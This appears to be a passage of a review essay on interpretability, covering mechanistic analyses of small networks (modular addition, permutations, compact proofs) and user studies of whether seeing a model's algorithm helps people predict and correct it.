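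Jonas and Kording suggest several reasons why the methods missed the design. A game uses many kinds of computation at once, so damage to a part shows little about its function. They would have learned more from a program that repeated a single operation, such as the same addition. They could also have searched for an adder if they had known the chip contains adders. And they did not look for a hierarchy, in which transistors form gates and gates form adders.

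The simulation predicts everything the chip will do, even after damage, so the researchers had structural transparency in the weaker sense of knowing all the parts and connections. Their analyses did not give them functional transparency. But because they already knew the design, the study tested only whether a set of popular methods would reveal it, not whether a determined investigator would have discovered it from the same data. Jonas and Kording blame the methods and do not claim that neuroscientists are unable to understand a chip.

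*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) claims that research on AI repeats the mistake by laying "correlation maps" over systems. One of its examples is activation patching, in which researchers copy a network's internal activity on one input into its run on another and see how the output changes. Patching is an experiment rather than a correlation, but so was jamming transistors, which gave misleading results because no hypothesis about the algorithm guided it.

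*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) points out a further difficulty with neural networks. Researchers normally check a method on cases where they know the answer, but nobody has a design document for a trained network.

### The worm with a wiring map

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, one of the closest biological counterparts to the chip, usually has 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped how they connect but can still explain only part of the worm's behaviour. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) cite the worm as evidence that even an exhaustive map of a neural network's circuits would not be enough to understand the network. They add that researchers already have a network's exact calculation, which is a complete program of its behaviour, and do not regard it as sufficient for understanding.

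The worm is weaker evidence for this than the chip. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not what each connection does to a signal. Jonas and Kording explain that biologists can't yet reconstruct details such as which chemical each connection uses and how its current varies with voltage. Even with a perfect map, a biologist will make wrong predictions if they assume that a connection inhibits a neuron when it actually excites it. An artificial neural network's weights supply this kind of information, so the worm can't show how much people would understand if they had it.

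### Addition on a circle

Researchers have had more success with small networks trained on arithmetic. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, so 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5, because 7 divided by 5 leaves 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer and 512 hidden units to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training. The network soon got these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it started to get nearly all the rest right too. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

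According to Nanda and colleagues, the network adds two numbers a and b modulo P by rotating around a circle. It places a at the angle wa and b at the angle wb, where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k, called the *frequency*, determines how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle. The network's first layer computes the coordinates of the two points, which are cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for b.

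Adding the numbers now means adding their angles. The network has only the coordinates, but two standard identities give the coordinates of the combined angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network then needs a score for every possible answer c. Another identity provides it:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

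A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For a prime P and any k from 1 to P − 1, this happens only if a + b − c is a multiple of P, which means c is the right answer. Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) do not depend on a or b, they can be weights, so this last step is only multiplication by weights and addition.

For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, consecutive numbers are 72° apart. The number 3 is at 216°, with coordinates (−0.809, −0.588), and 4 is at 288°, with coordinates (0.309, −0.951). The identities give

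cos(w(3 + 4)) = (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809

sin(w(3 + 4)) = (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

These are the coordinates of the point at 144°, where the number 2 is. The scores confirm it:

| Answer c | cos(wc) | sin(wc) | Score, cos(2π(7 − c)/5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.809 |
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.951 | 0.309 |
| 2 | −0.809 | 0.588 | **1** |
| 3 | −0.809 | −0.588 | 0.309 |
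| 4 | 0.309 | −0.951 | −0.809 |

If the network used only one frequency, the right answer among the 113 numbers on the circle would score 1 and the nearest wrong answers 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network instead uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. A wrong answer that scores nearly as high as the right one at one frequency usually scores poorly at others. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

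Nanda and colleagues found several kinds of evidence that the network works this way. Only six frequencies had appreciable strength in the first layer, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. Ten directions in the activity of the hidden units, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for almost everything the output weights respond to. Along each direction, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in activity. The sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores.

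They also altered the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the parts that the explanation leaves out were a slight hindrance. When they kept only the hidden activity outside the ten directions, the network did worse than it would have by giving every answer the same probability. These experiments are more informative than jamming transistors because the researchers had a hypothesis that predicted which changes would do harm.

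This network's outputs are almost always the correct sums, so nobody needs to know its algorithm to predict them. Knowing the algorithm helps with the other abilities, such as saying how a change would affect the network, and it also clarified how the network had learned. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would perform at each stage of training if it used only the five frequencies, and how well it would perform without them. The circular method began to form after about 1,400 passes through the training data and was in place by about 9,400, before performance on new sums suddenly improved. That improvement came as training removed the memorised answers. It was therefore the end of a gradual process, although the researchers still couldn't predict when it would happen.

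The explanation also has gaps. For 79 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula with a single frequency accounted for less than 85% of the variation. The analysis took a lot of manual work, and the researchers had the advantage of knowing exactly which function the network computes.

### A different way to do the same sums

Similar networks trained on the same task can learn different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Clock and the Pizza*, using networks trained on addition modulo 59. They gave the name "Clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had found. It requires multiplying coordinates of one input number by coordinates of the other. A transformer can do this with attention, which controls how much information the network takes from each part of the input, depending on the input itself. Zhong and colleagues also trained a network whose attention was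 constant, so it could not multiply this way. It still placed the numbers on circles, but it used a different method, which they call the "Pizza".

The Pizza works with the point halfway between a and b. Modulo 5, three different pairs of numbers add up to 2:

| Sum | Angles | Direction of the midpoint from the centre | Twice that direction | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 72° and 72° | 72° | 144° | 1 |
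| 0 + 2 | 0° and 144° | 72° | 144° | 0.31 |
| 3 + 4 | 216° and 288° | 252° | 504°, the same as 144° | 0.81 |

All three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and doubling the direction gives 144°, the angle for 2. ReLU units can do the doubling approximately without multiplying the inputs. They can compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score for an answer c is roughly

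|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. Because of the first factor, the Pizza favours the right answer less strongly for 0 + 2 than for 1 + 1.

The method fails if the two numbers are opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite. The network compensates for this with several circles of different frequencies, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another.

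This weakness allowed Zhong and colleagues to tell the methods apart. When they removed all but one of the circles from the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain values of a − b, as the Pizza formula implies. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention was 100% accurate with three circles, and its accuracy with only one did not depend on a − b. When the researchers isolated a circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

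Before the damage, nobody could have distinguished the two networks by their answers alone. But someone who knew which algorithm each network used could have predicted which sums it would get wrong afterward. At least in this case, knowing the algorithm and not just the function improved prediction, one of the abilities that constitute understanding.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention and the width of the networks, and found a fairly sharp boundary between Clock and Pizza. But many networks used neither. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and the figure was 6% to 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, which the researchers left for later analysis. An explanation of one network therefore may not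 apply to another trained on the same sums.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks run the same algorithm at a more abstract level. It likens this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, a way of identifying a number from several pieces of partial information. Both networks combine several frequencies, each narrowing down the answer. However, a description that covers both networks omits the difference that predicts their errors, so whether they share an algorithm depends on how much detail the description needs.

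Choosing the wrong mathematical terms can also make a simple algorithm look complicated. Earlier researchers could see the weights of networks trained on modular multiplication, but they looked for patterns with the numbers in their usual order. The networks seemed to use all frequencies at once, which the researchers took as a sign that they use a less interpretable method than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 uses only a few frequencies if the numbers are arranged as successive powers of one number. Modulo 5, for instance, the powers of 2 are 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4 and 2³ = 3. To multiply 3 by 4, one can add their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. The powers repeat every four steps, so 2⁵ is the same as 2¹, and the answer is 2. The network turns multiplication into addition in this way and then does the addition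 on a circle.

### A disagreement about permutations

A permutation is a rearrangement of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations. Carrying out one permutation and then another is equivalent to a single permutation, called their product. Two groups of researchers trained the same kind of network to compute these products and came to different conclusions about how it works.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes a generalisation of the Clock. In this account, the network represents each permutation by a matrix, a grid of numbers, chosen so that multiplying the matrices for two permutations gives the matrix for their product. To score an answer c for the product ab, the network multiplies the matrices for a, b and the reverse of c, then adds up the numbers on the diagonal to get the trace. If c is right, the reverse of c undoes ab, and the trace is as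 large as possible. For rotations of a circle, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the Clock's score.

Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found no matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They concluded that the hidden units instead test simple facts about the product, such as whether it moves the object in place 5 to place 1.

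To see how a unit could do this, suppose the network applies b first and then a. Permutation b moves the object from place 5 to some place x, and permutation a moves whatever is in some place y to place 1. The product therefore moves the object from place 5 to place 1 exactly when x = y. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the unit receives the equivalent of 6 − 2y from a and 2x − 6 from b, which add up to 2(x − y). If x = 4 and y = 2, the unit outputs 4, which means that the object doesn't move from place 5 to place 1. If x = y, it outputs 0. But ReLU turns negative sums into 0, so the unit also outputs 0 when x < y, and the network needs another unit with the signs reversed to separate the two cases. Together, the results for all 25 combinations of starting place and final place identify the permutation.

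The permutations that move an object from place 5 to place 1 form a coset. Stander and colleagues found that nearly all the hidden units responded to cosets. In 126 of the 128 networks they trained on permutations of five objects, removing the units that did not respond to cosets did not change their accuracy.

Some of the evidence for the matrix account fits both explanations. The simplest matrices for permutations of five objects have five rows and five columns, and the trace of each matrix counts the objects that its permutation leaves in place. When ab is followed by the reverse of c, these are the objects that ab and c move to the same place. A network that checks facts about individual objects and adds up the matches gets the same number. So a score that rises and falls with the trace doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices.

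Stander and colleagues therefore tested distinctive predictions of their theory. If ReLU only loses information that the network could use, replacing it with the absolute value should help, because |2(x − y)| is 0 only when x = y. When they did this without retraining the networks, accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell. They also reversed the sign of the contribution from a, which should stop the contributions from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. When they reversed both signs, accuracy returned to 100%. They argue that the matrix theory does not predict the improvement with absolute values.

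This is strong evidence for cosets, but it comes from one side of the dispute, and failing to find matrix multiplication does not prove that the network doesn't use it. Even with complete access to a small network and a thorough mathematical theory of its task, two groups disagreed about the algorithm. Stander and colleagues themselves noticed the patterns that suggested matrices before they thought of cosets.

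### Several explanations of one network

Experiments settled some questions in these cases, but they do not always leave a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple functions with yes-or-no inputs, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several incompatible explanations that passed the same tests. Williams and colleagues count this among the significant critiques of mechanistic interpretability. Circuits are so hard to find that nobody could list all the candidates in a large network.

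The counting network for the coloured shapes shows how this can happen. Its output is 1 − u + 2v, where u = ReLU(r + c) and v = ReLU(r + c − 1). One explanation is that u and v together record how many of the two features, redness and being a cylinder, the object has, and that the label is 0 if it has exactly one. Another is that the network records two separate facts, with v equal to 1 if both features are present and u − v equal to 1 if at least one is. The output can then be written as 1 − (u − v) + v, so the label is 1 if the object has both features or neither.

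A researcher might test the counting explanation by taking a red box and replacing its count of 1 with the red cylinder's count of 2. This changes u from 1 to 2 and v from 0 to 1, and the output becomes 1, as predicted. To test the other explanation, the researcher might change only the value of "both features are present" from false to true. This makes the same changes to u and v, so the two tests are the same experiment and both explanations pass.

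Only inputs other than the four objects can distinguish the two explanations. For r = c = 0.5, the counting explanation correctly gives 0, while the explanation in terms of two facts has no obvious answer because neither feature is clearly present or absent. An explanation that passes a set of tests therefore deserves confidence only for the kinds of input and change that the tests cover.

### Measuring an explanation by the proof it permits

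*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proposes a more demanding test. People who understand how a network gets its answers should be able to use that knowledge to prove its accuracy with less work than trying every input. An explanation is better if it allows a shorter proof and a guaranteed accuracy closer to the network's true accuracy.

Knowing how a network adds modulo 113 could shorten a proof that it is always right. Without that knowledge, someone would have to run the network on all 12,769 sums and check that the right answer scores higher than each of the 112 wrong ones, which takes 1,430,128 comparisons. If the network followed the Clock formula exactly, its scores would depend only on a + b − c, so the comparisons would be the same for every sum and 112 would be enough. If it followed the Pizza formula exactly, its scores would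 also depend on a − b, which has 113 possible values, so a proof would need at most 12,656 comparisons.

A real network follows such a formula only approximately, so a proof has to cover the worst-case effect of the deviations. Suppose each of the 512 hidden units could shift the difference between two scores by up to 0.01. If the shifts were random, they would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.2. Without further checks, however, the proof has to allow for all the shifts being in the same direction, for a total of 5.12. This is more than the margin of about 2.4 between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer when five frequencies count equally, so the proof would fail even if the network never made a mistake.

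Gross and colleagues tested their proposal on small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. They wrote many computer-assisted proofs of the networks' accuracy and compared them. Shorter proofs seemed both to require and to provide more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism led to better guarantees. They also found that the build-up of small errors with no recognisable structure was a major obstacle.

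Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to the dispute about permutations in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. They tried to unify the two earlier accounts by describing further structure in the networks, and turned their description into a proof of accuracy. The proof gave useful guarantees for many of the networks, but not all. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone, so by this measure both were incomplete, even though each had evidence in its favour.

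The length of a proof is objective, but it does not directly measure what people understand. A computer can check a short proof that nobody could use to predict a network's mistakes. The method also requires an exact definition of the right answer. Such a definition is easy to give for sums, permutations and the largest number in a list, but nobody has a formula for deciding which photographs show a cat. Researchers could prove how accurate a cat-recognition network is on a fixed collection of labelled photographs, but this would not guarantee anything about its accuracy on new ones.

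## Experiments on people who are shown how a model works

The people who worked out how small networks add were specialists who could rerun and alter the networks as often as they liked. Most people who deal with a model have a few minutes and no way to experiment on it like this. Since about 2018, several research groups have tested what these people gain from seeing how a model works. Most of the models were short formulas or lists of rules, so participants could see the complete algorithm. If they still mispredicted the model's output or overlooked its mistakes, seeing the algorithm was not enough for them to understand it.

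### Pricing apartments with a model's help

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with the help of a linear formula. One version of the formula started with a constant and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other also used the number of bedrooms, the total number of rooms, the maintenance fee, the time on the market, and the distances to a subway station and a school.

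Some participants saw the formula's weights and others saw only its predictions. There were two formulas, so this made four groups. In the first two experiments, a fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, including those that the shorter formula did not use. For nearly all the apartments, the two formulas gave the same prediction after rounding. Differences between the groups therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

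In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The distance between the guess and the prediction measures how well they could predict the model, the first of the three abilities that make up understanding.

People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. People who saw the eight-feature formula predicted it worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned to compare the eight-feature and no-formula groups, but they found the same difference when they repeated the experiment. Anyone with a calculator and some time could have worked out either formula's prediction, so the result is better evidence of what people do with eight weights for a flat payment of $2.50 than of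 what they are able to do.

The researchers also expected people to follow the model more closely if it was short and visible. Doing so would have made participants more accurate on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were. But the group with the visible two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than the group with the hidden eight-feature one. They reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant in the second experiment.

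Closeness to the model's prediction is a crude measure, since someone may have had the same price in mind already. In the third experiment, participants therefore priced every apartment before they knew there was a model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers calculated the *weight of advice*:

|final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. By this measure, too, the researchers found no significant difference between the short visible formula and the long hidden one. Attributing the hidden formula's predictions to a human expert instead of a model also made no significant difference.

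### Catching the model's mistakes

The last two apartments in the first experiment were meant to expose a weakness in the formula, which doesn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Both had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers invented, had three. For the invented apartment, the formula gives $726,000 for its 726 square feet and adds $700,000 for its two extra bathrooms.

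All the groups with a model gave higher prices for these apartments than the group without one. For the invented apartment, people who saw the formula also stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people who did not. Only some of the later experiments repeated this result:

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people who saw the formula correct the invented apartment's price less? |
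|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the United States | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | People did not guess the model's prediction, and half of them got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. One was anchoring, the tendency of a number in view to pull later estimates towards it. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess about the model when they gave their own price. Those who knew the formula had guessed accurately, so they were looking at a high number. The others had apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and guessed too low. Seeing this lower number may have made their own prices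 more accurate.

The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, but people who saw the formula still did worse, so anchoring on their own guesses can't explain the difference. The researchers' other explanation was information overload, in which the numbers on the screen kept people from noticing that the apartment was strange. A warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual eliminated the difference between the groups, as expected if overload was the cause.

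"Overload" seems a strong word, however, because the fourth experiment used only the two-feature formula. Displaying bathrooms and floor area may also have drawn attention away from bedrooms, which the formula leaves out, and the warning would have corrected this too. The difference between the two explanations matters because a shorter formula would reduce overload but might narrow people's attention further.

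People who saw the short formula were the best at predicting the model, but they were worse at correcting its most obvious mistake than people whose formula was hidden. The study also contains some evidence that transparency helps people foresee mistakes, which is not quite the same as correcting them while pricing an apartment. The researchers had noticed that the formula gave bathrooms a very large weight, realised that it would overvalue extra ones, and designed the test around this mistake. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. The formula thus helped specialists who were looking for a fault but hindered laypeople who were pricing apartments. None of the experiments tested estate agents or data scientists, and the researchers accept that such people might behave differently.

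### Which rules take effort to use

Other experiments showed people the rule and varied it. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied what makes decision sets (collections of separate if-then rules) hard to use.

The rules described what food or medicine would suit fictional aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand in the style of those that machine learning produces. Each question gave three facts about an alien. Participants had to choose something that the rules recommended, check a recommendation, or say whether changing one fact would make a difference. These tasks test two of the abilities in the definition of understanding: predicting outputs and saying how a change would alter them. They don't test the ability to foresee failure, because the rules were correct by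 definition.

The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of times a condition appeared in them, and the number of new concepts. A new concept could have its own definition, as in this pair of lines:

- "Gloomy" means raining or tired.
- If the alien is hungry and gloomy, recommend soup.

Or it could stay inside the rule, without a name:

- If the alien is hungry and is either tired or in the rain, recommend soup.

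Each additional concept added about six seconds to the time people needed, and each additional line added about one second. Overall, new concepts slowed people by around 20 seconds and greater length by around 10, although the effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repeating conditions had no significant effect. To the researchers' surprise, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own definition than when it was written into the rule, even though the two versions are logically equivalent. The researchers suspect that the separate definitions made the rules harder to scan.

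None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The instructions put accuracy ahead of speed, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking more time. The people in the analysis were also already good at the task. Of 900 recruits, 367 met the requirements, which included getting a set of practice questions right. According to the researchers, many of the others were rushing to get paid, but the experiment can't show how many would have failed even if they had tried.

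Even the people who remained, who had the complete rule and could apply it, did worse on questions about a change than on questions about the output. In the experiments on length, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high for questions about a change. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which accepted any correct combination of food or drug types when people chose a recommendation themselves.

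In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work out a model's prediction for a given input and what it would predict if the input changed slightly. The more operations the model performed on an input, the less accurate people were.

By this count, a decision tree with a million endpoints is easier to follow than a linear formula with 100 inputs, because any one case may take only 20 tests. But the count measures how easy it is to follow a single case, not how well people understand the model as a whole.

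How well people understand a transparent model also depends on the form it takes. Lage and colleagues mention an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) that compared decision sets with rule lists. In a rule list, each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did, so a reader of the fifth rule has to keep the first four in mind. People described the boundary between the model's answers faster and more accurately with decision sets than with rule lists. In another study, on credit decisions, people were more accurate with tables than with other kinds of model. Both studies compared readable models with each other, so they don't show how people would have done without seeing any rules.

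### Working memory and practice

Researchers often attribute such difficulties to the limits of working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items, plus or minus two. Later estimates are lower. In an influential 2001 review, Nelson Cowan argued for about four when people can neither rehearse the items nor combine them.

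An item in this sense is a *chunk*, which can contain a lot of information if the person already knows how it fits together. The digits 178919141969 are twelve items to somebody who reads them one by one, but three to somebody who recognises the years of the French Revolution, the outbreak of the First World War and the first moon landing. A limit of four chunks therefore doesn't translate into a limit on the number of weights or rules in a model.

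The limit on working memory also doesn't apply directly when the rules stay on the screen, as they did in the experiment with the aliens, because people can look up any definition they have forgotten. Working memory matters more when someone has to consider several parts of a model together, for instance to see how the weights for bathrooms and floor area combine for a tiny apartment with three bathrooms. Someone could understand each weight correctly without considering their combined effect.

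Sokol and Vogt describe how people form chunks through repeated exposure to new information and can later retrieve them from long-term memory. This may explain why new concepts took so much time in the experiment with aliens. The researchers asked about a different alien in each question so that participants would not generalise from one question to the next. Participants therefore had to absorb the definition of a term such as "gloomy" without using it long enough for it to become a chunk, whereas programmers name their subroutines because they expect to use them many times.

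Two other results suggest that practice and familiarity help. Lage and colleagues cite research by Schmid and colleagues (2016) in which people sometimes worked out a program's result faster when they recognised its intermediate concepts. And in a pilot for the apartment experiments, participants priced each apartment before seeing the model's prediction. Over time, people who could see the short formula began to give prices closer to the model's predictions than the other groups did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned the two weights from the previous examples. They regard this as a potential benefit of simple, transparent models, but it interfered with their measurements, so they changed the design to prevent it.

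Experiments that last a quarter of an hour mostly test people before they can form new chunks, which are patterns remembered as single units. A doctor who uses the same risk score every day for years might come to recognise typical patterns of inputs and know what score to expect. Short experiments can't show whether this happens. A study that taught chess grandmasters some concepts from a chess program came closer to testing people with relevant expertise.

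### Misreading a model in plain view

People can also read every part of a model correctly and draw the wrong conclusion from its layout. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues saw this happen with decision trees in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). The 168 participants who worked in schools dealt with models that predicted whether a student would fail the final year of high school, and the 168 who worked in real estate dealt with models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000.

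Each participant saw two of four presentations: a decision tree with its diagram, a linear formula, a black box (a random forest) without SHAP, and the black box with SHAP. SHAP is a post-hoc explanation method that gives each input a share of the credit for a particular output. All four presentations also included a summary that ranked the inputs by their overall importance to the model.

The participants had to say what the model would predict for a student or house, and which input mattered most to its predictions. They did worst on the second question when they had the tree. Many chose the input at the root, where the tree starts, or one at the end of a branch, even though the summary showed that another input mattered more.

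The root of a decision tree can mislead people about which feature matters most. Suppose a tree first splits students by whether they are over 18. It predicts that those over 18 will fail if they have more than 10 absences, and that the rest will fail if they have more than 12. Age is at the root, but it affects the prediction only for students with 11 or 12 absences, while a change in absences can alter the prediction for any student. Someone could follow every path through this tree correctly and still believe that its predictions depend mainly on age.

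The question partly explains these scores, because it was about the model as a whole but was presented alongside one particular student or house. Bell and colleagues report that some participants answered for that case instead, so they think the scores understate how well people could identify the most important input. The question doesn't fully explain the result for trees, since it caused less trouble with the linear formula and with SHAP.

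People were about as good at predicting the black box as at predicting the readable models, and the difference was not significant. In the school study, participants predicted best when they had the black box without SHAP, the condition that gave them the least information. Bell and colleagues conclude that people can know what a system does without knowing how it works, and compare this to using a television.

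This is some evidence that people can predict a model's outputs without functional transparency, but it is weaker than it looks. All the participants had the summary of the most important inputs. They also knew the subject, so a teacher who expected a student to fail might have guessed that the model would agree, without knowing anything about the model. Each participant answered only one such question per model, with two possible answers. Following the branches of a tree should make the right answer easy to find, and the whole survey took about ten minutes on average. The participants had relevant jobs, but the study doesn't show what they would learn from using one of these models for a year, or what a data scientist could learn from the diagrams.

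In about a third of cases, participants said the system had confused them. Among the school workers, those who said this were considerably worse at predicting the outputs than those who did not, except when they had the black box without SHAP. Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information helps people who can absorb it and harms those who can't. But people who found the task difficult for other reasons may have reported confusion afterwards. Some groups in this comparison had only 14 members.

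Withholding information also has drawbacks. Kulesza and colleagues (2013), cited by Lage and colleagues, varied how truthful and how complete a recommendation system's explanations were, and found that completeness was important for forming an accurate picture of the system. Teaching people how to read a tree may be a better response to confusion than withholding information, and Bell and colleagues themselves raise the possibility of more training in concepts such as feature importance.

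### Confidence as a measure of understanding

Researchers often ask people what they think of a system instead of testing what they know about it. In Springer and Whittaker's *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018), the two kinds of evidence support different conclusions. They built the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. It adds up weights for 600 words, which it learned from 6,249 short diary entries whose writers had rated their own mood. Its estimates explained only a quarter of the variation in mood and were off by an average of about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

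Everybody who used the program saw a needle that moved as they typed. One version also coloured each word according to its weight, which showed users nearly the entire algorithm. Springer and Whittaker first observed and interviewed 12 university students. Only half of those who had seen just the needle formed an accurate idea of how the program worked. One of them wondered whether it was responding to the tone of their voice, but their confusion seemed to clear up when they later saw the coloured words. This is evidence that transparency helped people understand the system, though it comes from a handful of interviews and not from a test of whether people could predict what the program would do.

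Next, 41 people from Mechanical Turk each wrote about 100 words on an emotional experience and rated the program's accuracy. Springer and Whittaker compared the program's rating of each text with the writer's own. People who saw only the needle judged the program almost entirely by whether it agreed with them. The correlation between the size of the disagreement and perceived accuracy was −0.90. This relation nearly disappeared among those who also saw the coloured words.

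The colours lowered people's opinion of the program if it had agreed with them and raised their opinion if it had strongly disagreed. Using a statistical model, Springer and Whittaker estimated the effect at about −1.4 points when there was no disagreement and about +0.7 when the two ratings were two points apart. These figures are rough because one group had 23 people and the other had 18. The researchers' explanation is that people who were already satisfied noticed errors in individual words, while people whose expectations the program had violated were reassured that it was doing something sensible.

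Lower confidence may be justified. One participant had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the program counted "thrilled" as very positive. This person had found a real weakness, because a program that adds up separate words can't take account of "not". They could now predict that it would misread other negated phrases. But some participants who saw the coloured words may have forgiven a bad rating too easily. Perceived accuracy doesn't show whether a change of opinion was justified. A better test would have been to ask participants where the needle would go for a sentence such as "The party was not bad".

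Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, report a related result from 100 people who tried both versions. The users expected the version with coloured words to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. Their expectation was mistaken, because both versions ran the same formula. Springer and Whittaker recommend simple feedback at first, partly because it hides possible errors while users form a working idea of the system. That may be reasonable for a diary program, but users of a system that makes serious decisions may need to see its errors.

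Confidence is an especially poor guide to understanding because people tend to overrate how well they grasp a mechanism. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described experiments in which people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips. The participants rated their understanding lower after trying to write out, step by step, how the devices work. People who often use a zip can easily mistake their familiarity with what it does for an understanding of how it works.

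In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of AI give people an illusion of understanding. Participants without a technical background used SHAP's explanations of individual cases to form an idea of how a model behaves in general. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it. The drop shows that they had overestimated themselves, but it doesn't measure how much they did understand. Someone who becomes less sure after such an examination may still predict the model better than someone who never saw an explanation. Because the experiment included only non-technical users, it can't show whether experts have the same illusion, or whether better tools would help them notice it sooner.

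### Explanations that language models write

Most of these studies date from 2018 to 2022 and concern models with few parts. People can't read the algorithm of a large language model at all, so recent experiments use explanations that the models themselves write. Such an explanation may be plausible but unfaithful, with little relation to how the model arrived at its answer. These experiments therefore test the usefulness of a text rather than of functional transparency.

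In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested 28 volunteers with answers from GPT-4, a model from 2023. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer, and a follow-up question that differed from the original. They predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. They were instructed to predict GPT-4's answer rather than give their own.

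The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%, which is about 15 more correct answers out of 700.

| How the follow-up question differed | Correct without the explanation | Correct with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It changed an assumption in the original | 36% | 40% |
| It added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| It replaced a key word | 76% | 80% |
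| It replaced a quantity word, such as "all" with "some" | 82% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 wrote it freely | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote it freely | 46% | 47% |
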